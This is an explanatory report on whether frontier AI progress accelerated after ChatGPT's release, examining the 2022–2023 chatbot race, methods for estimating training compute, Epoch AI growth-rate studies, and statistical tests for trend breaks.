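# Did frontier AI trends speed up after ChatGPT? Compute, spending, releases and benchmarks before and after 2022

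## What the race was and what a faster trend would look like

The chatbot race is the open competition among AI companies that followed the release of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, on 30 November 2022. Within four months Microsoft, Google and the start-up Anthropic had all released rivals, and newspapers were writing about an arms race. Many people believe this competition made frontier AI advance faster. A frontier model is one at or near the top of its time by compute or by capability. If they are right, something grew at a higher rate after late 2022 than before. To check this, we have to choose which quantity to measure and decide what a higher rate would look like on a chart.

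### The first year

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a free research preview meant to collect feedback. Its staff had taken a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, and tuned it for conversation using dialogues written by human trainers and the trainers' rankings of alternative answers. Despite this modest launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day by early February 2023, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose that Picciano (2023) reprinted in a blog post. By comparison, Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

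Google was the first company to react with alarm. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that its management had declared a "code red". According to a memo and an audio recording they obtained, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups and reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Google's own researchers had developed the core technology behind ChatGPT, and the company already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival it. But Google had a reason to hold back, because digital ads brought in more than 80% of its revenue and people who get a full answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that the company also asked its founders for help.

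On 23 January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft, its third after those of 2019 and 2021. Microsoft also promised to spend more on the supercomputers that train OpenAI's models. It did not disclose the amount of the investment, according to DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023).

On 6 February, Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard was a Google chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and at first only selected testers could use it. The next day Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Critics called both launches rushed, and BuzzFeed News reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after users spotted a factual error in a promotional video for Bard.

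On 14 March, Anthropic offered Claude to customers after some months of closed testing (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). Rappler described the model, from a company Alphabet had backed, as a direct competitor to OpenAI's products. OpenAI announced GPT-4 the same day (Willison, 2023). OpenAI's *GPT-4* reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. The following week, Google opened a sign-up page for Bard to people in the United States and Britain (*Try Bard and share your feedback*). Wright (2023) wrote in *Earthling* that the AI arms race had "heated up".

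The rest of 2023 was largely about hardware. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that the computing capacity the industry added each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year. Nvidia's H100 chip led the surge, which followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini, the family of models that would replace those behind Bard. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent out his own "Code Red" memo in December 2025 because Gemini was gaining ground.

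People widely described this as a race at the time, including those running it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told journalists at the Bing event that "the race starts today", Semafor reported. Roose's column four days earlier was titled "How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race". Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) warned on 31 January that whatever restraint Google and Meta had shown might now erode; Meta had taken down a language model called Galactica after three days of criticism from scholars. The best-known statement is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked them to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientists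 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk.

These accounts are good evidence that companies were competing openly and rushing products out, but much weaker evidence that the underlying technology had begun to advance faster. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in BuzzFeed News, complained of "faster and faster rollouts", but companies can release products faster while the models behind them improve at the same pace as before. The first products of the race came from work that began before it. ChatGPT was built on a model from early 2022, Bard was built on a system Google had unveiled two years earlier, and OpenAI had spent six months refining GPT-4 before releasing it.

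Rivalry between labs was not new either. *The race of the AI labs heats up*, in The Economist, quoted an estimate by Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI scientist, that nobody was more than two to six months ahead of anybody else, which suggests that several labs had been competing closely for some time. In the post that announced Bard, Pichai said that the largest AI computations were doubling in scale every six months. Any speed-up after ChatGPT therefore has to be measured against a pace that was already fast.

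### How to read a growth rate

In the TIME article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, Henshall (2023) attributes progress in AI to compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the easiest of these to count. A model learns through a vast number of small adjustments to the numbers inside it, each of which takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic operations, usually abbreviated as FLOP (floating-point operations). The Perceptron Mark I of 1957, which learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, took about 700,000 FLOP to train. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty billion billion times as many.

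Growth of this kind is exponential, which means the quantity multiplies by about the same number, the growth factor, every year. Epoch AI puts the growth factor at 5 for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. On a chart with a linear axis, the top model of three years ago is 1/125 as high as today's, and everything older looks flat. The curve therefore seems to take off shortly before the chart ends, whatever year that is. In a chart made in 2023, growth would have seemed to take off around the release of ChatGPT, and in one made in 2019, around 2018.

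A logarithmic scale removes the illusion because equal distances on it represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose steepness shows the growth factor, and a real change of pace appears as a bend.

People express the same growth rate as a yearly multiple, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. At 5x a year, a quantity multiplies by 5^t after t years, so it doubles when 5^t = 2. That gives a doubling time of log 2 / log 5 = 0.301 / 0.699 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Since the base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.699, the same rate is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. A ten-thousandfold rise, or four orders of magnitude, would then take 5.7 years, which fits Epoch AI's rough figure for the whole rise since 2020.

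Pichai's doubling every six months comes to 4x a year. The difference between his 4x and Epoch AI's 5x does not show an acceleration, because Epoch AI's rate is for frontier language models and already covers the years on both sides of ChatGPT, whereas Pichai was speaking loosely of the largest AI computations of any kind. The difference is still large once it compounds. Over four years, 4x a year multiplies a quantity by 256, and 5x a year by 625.

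### Continuation, jump or steeper slope

Suppose some quantity grew fivefold a year until the end of 2022. It could then have kept growing at that rate. It could have made a jump, a one-off shift in level, and then continued growing at the old rate. Or there could have been a break, a date when the growth rate changes, in this case to a faster one. In the invented numbers below, the jump is an extra factor of four during 2023, and the faster rate after the break is 10x a year.

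| End of year | Old line continues | One jump | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2022 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2023 | 125 | 500 | 250 |
| 2024 | 625 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2025 | 3,125 | 12,500 | 25,000 |

At the end of 2023, the jump has produced a higher level than the steeper slope. A year later the two levels are equal, so someone who knew only the 2022 and 2024 levels could not tell which change had happened. In the third year, the steeper slope produces the higher level. The two are much harder to distinguish in real series, which contain only a handful of frontier models a year and include some values that are estimates.

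A one-time fourfold jump puts the new line about ten months ahead of the old one, which grows 5x a year, and the lead stays at ten months. With the steeper slope, the new line is twice as high as the old one after one year, four times as high after two and eight times after three, and the ratio keeps doubling every year. People who say that ChatGPT "sped up AI" may mean either pattern, but only the steeper slope is a lasting acceleration.

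The race could still have made a difference even if the old trend merely continued, because exponential growth takes more and more effort to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year and that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49x as much performance every year. Together these give growth of 5.2x a year, close to the growth in training compute, and most of it comes from higher spending. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Henshall in 2023 that companies would keep raising their spending until it was no longer worth it, after which compute would grow only as fast as it became cheaper. On these figures, growth would then fall from about 5x a year to about 1.5x.

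Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. If costs grow 3.5x a year, a $100 million training run becomes a $4.3 billion one three years later, and someone has to be willing to pay for it. The race may have created that willingness. If so, it had a large effect, even though the chart would show only the earlier trend continuing. A growth curve can't show whether the money would have come without the race.

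### Seven series that could disagree

AI progress has no single measure, and the measures people use respond to competition at different speeds and for different reasons. Training compute is the most direct measure but one of the slowest to respond. A company that decides to spend more must still get chips and data center space, and Epoch AI finds that the largest data centers take about two years to build. The cost of a single training run should follow compute, but it also depends on hardware prices. The computing power a dollar bought in AI chips hardly improved from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled, so the trend in cost could change in a year when the trend in compute did not. Industry-wide spending, and the computing power it buys, goes toward answering users' requests as well as training, so it can surge without individual training runs growing any faster. Epoch AI's figures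 show such a surge in newly added capacity, which grew roughly 6x in 2023, compared with about 2.5x a year since 2024.

Release cadence could speed up within weeks, since a company may only have to release what it already has, as Google did with LaMDA. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, depends on ideas. A race draws in people and money, which could speed up progress on efficiency, but it could also slow that progress by ending open publication. The Economist pointed out that Google's rivals got the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, because Google published it.

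Two series measure what the models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. This apparent speedup began nearly two years after ChatGPT and coincides with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. The second series is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR estimates as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. Although the two series cover many of the same models, their trends need not change at the same date or by the same amount, because the time horizon can multiply while the index only adds points.

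## Training compute of the largest models

Training compute has the longest record of the seven series. Researchers measured its growth at least twice before ChatGPT came out, so we know what pace they saw at the time. Nearly every number in the series is an estimate, which is its weakness.

### How researchers estimate it

A language model contains parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter for each token, and hence the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's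 database of models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10^23.

The other main method estimates compute from the hardware. The number of chips multiplied by their running time and peak speed gives the most operations the run could have performed. That figure is then multiplied by utilization, the fraction of peak speed achieved, which is typically 30% to 50% for large runs because chips wait for memory and for each other. The largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. Assuming 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

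The two methods can agree closely when a developer publishes enough detail for both. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually cited as *AI and Compute*, applied both to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and estimating from chip time gave 5.0 × 10^17.

If neither method is possible, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Epoch AI obtained its estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro this way. The method overestimates compute when a company finds a more efficient way to train, because its model scores higher than others trained with the same compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency.

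Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, whose 90% intervals extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. It uses GPT-4 as its example of the widest class because that estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Errors this large have a limited effect on a trend line fitted to hundreds of models, provided they aren't all in the same direction, but they matter a great deal when comparing two models.

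### Measurements from 2018 to 2026

Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI analyzed only about 15 models and found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly 10x a year. That pace did not last. If it had, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, well over a thousand times as much as GPT-4. Taking 10x a year as the normal pace before ChatGPT therefore implies that growth slowed during the race that followed.

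The end point of that series is also open to dispute. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but the list behind Epoch AI's current trend for notable models gives 6.5 × 10^20, about 200 times less. The figures probably differ because AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that most of the system's compute went into simulating those games, which can be counted either as training or as producing training data. The same ambiguity now arises with reasoning models.

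OpenAI later extended its series back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. AI funding went through several booms and busts in that period, with only a small effect on the compute that researchers used. So a funding boom does not necessarily change how fast compute grows, although none of those booms involved as much money as today's.

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) appeared nine months before ChatGPT and drew on more than 120 models. Training compute doubled every 20 months until about 2010, then about every six months, or 4x a year, which is much slower than OpenAI had found. Epoch AI also identified a separate group of very large models from big companies, starting in 2015 or 2016, whose compute doubled only every ten months, or 2.3x a year. Today's figure is 5x a year, but the gap does not prove that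 the race more than doubled the growth rate, because Epoch AI has since changed its definition of a frontier model, and the new definition by itself produces noticeably faster growth.

By 2024, Epoch AI had tripled its number of compute estimates. Its update covers "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, set a record on a recognized benchmark, have historical importance or are widely used. Their training compute grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, and 4.4x a year between the previous study in February 2022 and May 2024. The second rate is the update's closest measure of growth after ChatGPT, but its 90% interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x. Over those 27 months, growth of 1.5x a year multiplies compute by 2.5, and growth of 11.8x a year multiplies it by about 260. The data are therefore consistent with a sharp slowdown, no change or a large acceleration, and Epoch AI wrote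 that it could not rule out an acceleration.

The update also looked at individual companies. Google seemed the most likely to show an effect, given its "code red" in December 2022. The compute of Google DeepMind's top models grew about 5x a year from 2012 to May 2024 (90% interval 4x to 6x). Epoch AI checked whether growth sped up with Gemini Ultra, the largest of the Gemini models that Google announced a year after the code red, and found no decisive evidence that it did. Compute also grew 5x a year for OpenAI's top models and 7x for Meta's, with wider intervals.

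Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), according to a dashboard it updated in November 2026. For notable models of all kinds, its regression on 428 models gives growth of 4.7x a year since 2010, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. That is slightly above the 2024 estimate of 4.1x, but the two intervals overlap.

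| Published | Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, OpenAI | About 15 large systems | 2012–2018 | About 10x |
| 2022, Epoch AI | Milestone models | 2010–2022 | About 4x |
| 2022, Epoch AI | Very large company models | 2015/16–2022 | About 2.3x |
| 2024, Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x–4.6x) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | Notable models | February 2022–May 2024 | 4.4x (1.5x–11.8x) |
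| 2026, Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5x (4x–6x) |

The rows cover different sets of models as well as different dates, so the rise from 4.1x to 5x in the last column is not evidence that growth accelerated. How much these choices can affect the result and whether statistical tests detect a break are separate questions.

Epoch AI also split this growth into its parts, using 63 models released in 2018 or later that were among the ten largest when they came out. It found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. A company with more money can quickly buy more chips if they are available, but spending can do little to change the length of a run, and a company in a hurry has a reason to keep its runs short.

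### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to Grok 4

A trend line can miss changes in the largest models, so this section checks the growth rates against those models directly. In 2024, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, late May 2020) and calculated how much compute later models would have used if compute had grown 4x or 5x a year. The table repeats the calculation and adds Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

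| Model | Release | Expected at 4x | Expected at 5x | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

All three fall between the two lines. A 2020 forecast that compute would grow four- to fivefold a year would have predicted the largest training runs of the next five years to within a factor of about two, even without anticipating the race that began halfway through.

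With GPT-4 as the dividing point, training compute grew slightly more slowly after ChatGPT than before it. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute rose 67-fold in 2.8 years, or about 4.5x a year (67^(1/2.8)). From GPT-4 to Grok 4, it rose 25-fold in 2.3 years, or about 4.0x a year. GPT-4 marks the end of the earlier period even though it came out after ChatGPT, because OpenAI spent six months refining it before release, so its main training run was over before ChatGPT came out.

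This result depends heavily on the estimate of GPT-4's training compute, though. If OpenAI used three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, growth would have been 6.6x a year before GPT-4 and 2.5x a year after it. If OpenAI used a third as much, growth would have been 3.0x a year before and 6.4x a year after, a sharp acceleration. Errors of this size are well within Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-4. The average growth rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is 4.3x a year and doesn't depend on the GPT-4 estimate, but it can't show whether growth changed partway through.

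The record for training compute also rises unevenly. In Epoch AI's list, no model exceeded Gemini Ultra for 14 months after December 2023. The next record was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, seven times as much. Extending a study's data two months past the end of 2024 would therefore have changed its finding from a plateau to a jump.

Both recent records belong to xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, after the race had begun. Without xAI, the largest run on the list would be OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and growth since GPT-4 would be 3.3x a year. Epoch AI elsewhere lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, in a class it calls low-precision, which would reduce the rate to 1.8x a year. The old trend for the largest models therefore continued partly because a new competitor entered. This is some evidence that the race helped to sustain growth, though an established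 company might have trained a model as large if xAI had not.

The estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain, and the calculated growth rate since GPT-4 depends heavily on it. Epoch AI puts the training run at 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about the training of Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. For those assumptions it relied on public statements that it calls "often vague". An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit number format. At a utilization of 30% to 50%, 246 million hours would give 2.7 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than the listed 5 × 10^26, unless xAI did part of the work in a faster, less precise format. The lower range would put growth since GPT-4 at 3.1x to 3.8x a year.

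No run larger than Grok 4 has a sound estimate yet. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls the claim dubious and reports other estimates closer to 10^26. SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, said in a May 2026 stock market filing that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center, but the passage Willison (2026) quotes gives no compute figure. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. If growth has continued at 4x a year since Grok 4, the largest run as of early December 2026 should be about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times Grok 4.

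### What companies no longer disclose

The counting method requires the number of parameters and tokens, and the hardware method requires the number of chips and the length of the run. Leading companies now withhold most of this information. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the developers of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not disclose those systems' parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this probably reflects which developers still report them more than the actual size of the largest models. The report also says that recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute "cannot be fully substantiated", because American developers have not reported their training compute.

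*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose about their main models, likewise found training compute among the most opaque topics. IBM scored 95 out of 100, so companies can disclose this kind of information if they want to. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that Google, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Midjourney and Mistral earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size.

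The remaining evidence on training compute can be very limited. After the writer Ethan Mollick published a piece on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, Anthropic contacted him to explain that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison reproduced the note. The note is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but equally consistent with many other values below 10^26.

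Secrecy makes compute estimates less certain and also keeps some models out of the data. Epoch AI's trend for notable models excludes any model without a compute estimate. The list of included models ends in September 2025. Its entries from July 2025 onward are Grok 4, models from Chinese and Korean developers, and two OpenAI models with downloadable weights, but not GPT-5. Most of these models are far smaller than the largest training runs, so a trend that relied on them would understate growth at the frontier, and it would be hard to distinguish a real slowdown from a loss of data.

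### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The other difficulty, which would remain even if companies published everything, is that a newer and better model may not use more training compute. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

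Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers make the model useful. For reasoning models, this includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get better results from post-training at a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a developer that once had to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million.

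OpenAI could still have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't have time. Post-training at that size would have required more experiments, more data and more computing power for tests. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI's explanation is an inference from outside the company. If it is right, competition reduced the compute used to train OpenAI's flagship model and could explain a flat stretch in this series.

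By then, the largest models were no longer reliably the best. Epoch AI observed that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or growth of under 1.6x a year. The compute used to train the largest models kept growing at about 5x a year, but some of them, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. Before 2023, compute grew at a similar rate in both groups.

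OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated these figures from press reports. They suggest that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. Nearly all the growth rates above refer to final runs, since developers seldom report what they spend on experiments.

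It is also unclear which compute to count as part of a training run. A company may use a large model to write training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. A similar choice may account for a 200-fold difference between compute estimates for AlphaGo Zero.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months, which could not continue for much more than a year before post-training took up a large share of the total budget. After that, further growth would again require larger runs, and GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but Epoch AI's list does not yet include them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents Epoch AI's new estimates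 of the combined computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). These estimates avoid the need to decide what belongs to a particular run, but do not show how much compute went into any one model.

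## How the choice of models and dates changes the answer

In Epoch AI's data, the training compute of notable models grew 3.2x a year from 2010 to June 2020, just after GPT-3 came out. For models that ranked among the ten largest at release, the figure was 6.9x. Growth of 4x to 5x a year since ChatGPT is an acceleration compared with 3.2x and a slowdown compared with 6.9x.

Epoch AI's 2024 update covers 333 models released between 2010 and May 2024. It includes the full results of a search for breaks in the trend, which show how much each choice of models and dates matters.

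### Fitting four curves

Epoch AI fitted four curves to the logarithm of training compute. Three of them are versions of one formula, where C is training compute, t is the release date and T is the date of a possible break:

log C = a + b·t + [c·(t − T) + d, after T only]

A simple exponential has no terms in the brackets, so its slope is b throughout. A change of slope adds c, which gives two straight lines that meet at T. A change of slope with a jump also adds d, so the later line can start above or below the end of the earlier one. The growth rate of the remaining curve, a hyperbolic one, rises continuously, so the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale and has no break date.

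Adding c and d can never make the fit worse, because the fitting procedure can always leave them at zero. A fair comparison therefore has to penalize the extra numbers. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this:

BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of quantities estimated to fit the curve, and L, the likelihood, is how probable the data are if the curve is right. Lower scores are better. With 333 models, each extra quantity adds ln(333), or 5.8 points, to the score, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats a gap of less than 2 points between scores as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

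Epoch AI also used tenfold cross-validation. It split the models into ten groups, fitted each curve to nine of them, measured its error on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. A curve that fits a few unusual models too closely tends to predict the left-out models poorly. The two methods disagree on Google DeepMind's top models. A break with a jump has a much better BIC than a simple exponential (152.5 against 186.2), but the simple exponential predicts the left-out models slightly better, and Epoch AI kept it.

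Epoch AI used the bootstrap to measure how much a result depends on which models happen to be in the database, which neither method measures. It drew 1,000 new samples from its data, in which some models appeared several times and others not at all, and reran the whole analysis on each. The spread of the results gives the intervals.

Each run has to include the search for the break date, because that date is also unknown. *TasteVal* (2026), which looks for a break in how well AI systems choose experiments, gives an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the doubling time after the break. The interval narrows to 2.3 to 4.8 months if the date stays fixed. Epoch AI searched all dates that left at least ten models on each side and chose the one with the lowest BIC.

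### A break in the month of ChatGPT

One row of Epoch AI's results seems to show that growth in training compute sped up after ChatGPT's release. For all notable language models since June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the curve with a jump fits best if the break comes in November 2022. After that, training compute grows 71x a year.

The other figures in the row weaken the case for this. The 90% interval for the later growth rate runs from 3.9x to 9,773x a year, and the interval for the break date runs from January 2018 to November 2023, which is most of the period studied. The simple exponential has a better BIC (682.7 against 694.8) and also predicts held-out models better. The curve with a jump beat it in only 35% of the bootstrap samples.

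The published scores and significance tests imply a sample of 171 language models and a penalty for four extra quantities, which comes to 4 × ln(171) = 20.6 points. The break improved the fit by only 8.5 points, which leaves the 12-point gap. The formula above has three extra quantities (c, d and T), and a penalty for three would reduce the gap to about 7 points. That would still favor the simple exponential. There is a case for the heavier penalty, because a search over many dates will always turn up one that fits fairly well by luck.

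A rate of 71x a year is also hard to reconcile with the size of known training runs. At that rate, training compute would have grown about 600-fold from November 2022 to May 2024. The largest known training run grew only 2.5-fold from GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra, which was still the largest in May 2024.

Such a high rate can come out of the fit because the two lines do not have to meet. If the later line starts well below the end of the earlier one, it can climb very steeply and still fit the same points. For example, in a 2022 paper, Epoch AI split the models released since AlexNet at December 2017 and fitted each part separately. Compute grew about 9.5x a year in the earlier part and 6.3x in the later one, but only 4.3x over the whole period. Both parts are steeper than the whole because the earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, about 20 times lower. Reporting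 only the two slopes would overstate growth in both periods.

For the other groups of models, the 2024 search gave these results:

| Models | Curve with the lowest BIC | Lead over simple exponential | Break | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | Simple exponential | – | None | 4.1x |
| Ten largest | Change of slope with jump | 44 points | June 2018 | 4.4x |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | Change of slope | 21 points | January 2018 | 4.2x |
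| All notable language models | Simple exponential | – | None | 9.5x |
| Ten largest language models | Change of slope with jump | 16 points | June 2020 | 6.7x |

In the last row, the best-supported break in the compute of large language models is a slowdown that came before ChatGPT, though two versions of it fit almost equally well. A change of slope without a jump has a BIC only 0.6 points higher than one with a jump, does slightly better in cross-validation and gives later growth of 5.0x a year, the figure Epoch AI reports. Both versions put the break in June 2020, and both show a slowdown from a trend that averages 10x a year over the whole period. For the version without a jump, the 90% interval for the date runs from April 2019 to December 2021, so it ends before ChatGPT came out.

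The results in the table don't rule out a gradual acceleration. When fitted to all notable models, the hyperbolic curve scores only 2.7 points worse than the simple exponential and does slightly better in cross-validation. This is one reason Epoch AI did not rule out that growth had sped up.

### Which models count as the frontier

The number of models in a "top N" has very little effect on the growth rate. Epoch AI tried every value from 5 to 20, and the rate from 2010 to 2024 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. Epoch's change in its own definition should therefore make little difference. In January 2025, its data page defined frontier models as the top five by training compute at release, while its current documentation uses the top ten.

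Changing the kind of rule has a larger effect. In 2022, Epoch AI counted a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released within two years of it. The researchers had first picked the large models by eye, then chosen a threshold that reproduced their selection. On the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7x a year, compared with 5.3x for the top ten. Narrowing the sample to a single product line can change the result much more. OpenAI's top models grew 5.3x a year, but its flagship GPT models alone grew 10.9x. That estimate uses only five models, and its interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x.

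In its 2022 paper, Epoch AI advised against following only the models that set a new record, because a few unusually large projects can dominate such a series. The problem at the time was two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They set records so high that they stand for years, and models that don't beat them drop out of the sample. With both systems included, the paper lists seven record-setting models between 2016 and 2022. Without them it lists nine, because some later models then count as records. Excluding them also shortens the doubling time in the paper's table from 8.5 months to 7.5, though the paper's text gives the doubling time with both included as a full year.

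*AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) concluded that the trend had ended. It compared only the largest training runs and counted less than one doubling in compute between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the three years before. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a model trained with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3. Lyzhov was right that OpenAI's 10x a year had not lasted. But the finding of almost no growth depended on AlphaGo Zero, which by the estimates of the time had used two-thirds as much compute as GPT-3. Epoch AI's current estimate for AlphaGo Zero is far lower, which means GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much.

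The two AlphaGo systems, out of hundreds in the data, still affect the 2024 results. The slope changes in January 2018 whether or not they are included, but growth after that date is 3.3x a year with them and 4.2x without them. Over the six years to 2024, that difference compounds to a factor of about four.

Lohn used another rule, keeping only the models in Epoch AI's data that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line, with growth slowing after about 2017, fitted these models far better than a straight one, by 32 BIC points. He also pointed to the widening gaps between OpenAI's flagship models: about 250 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 500 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 1,000 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought the likely cause was diminishing returns, and that companies were growing more reluctant to spend.

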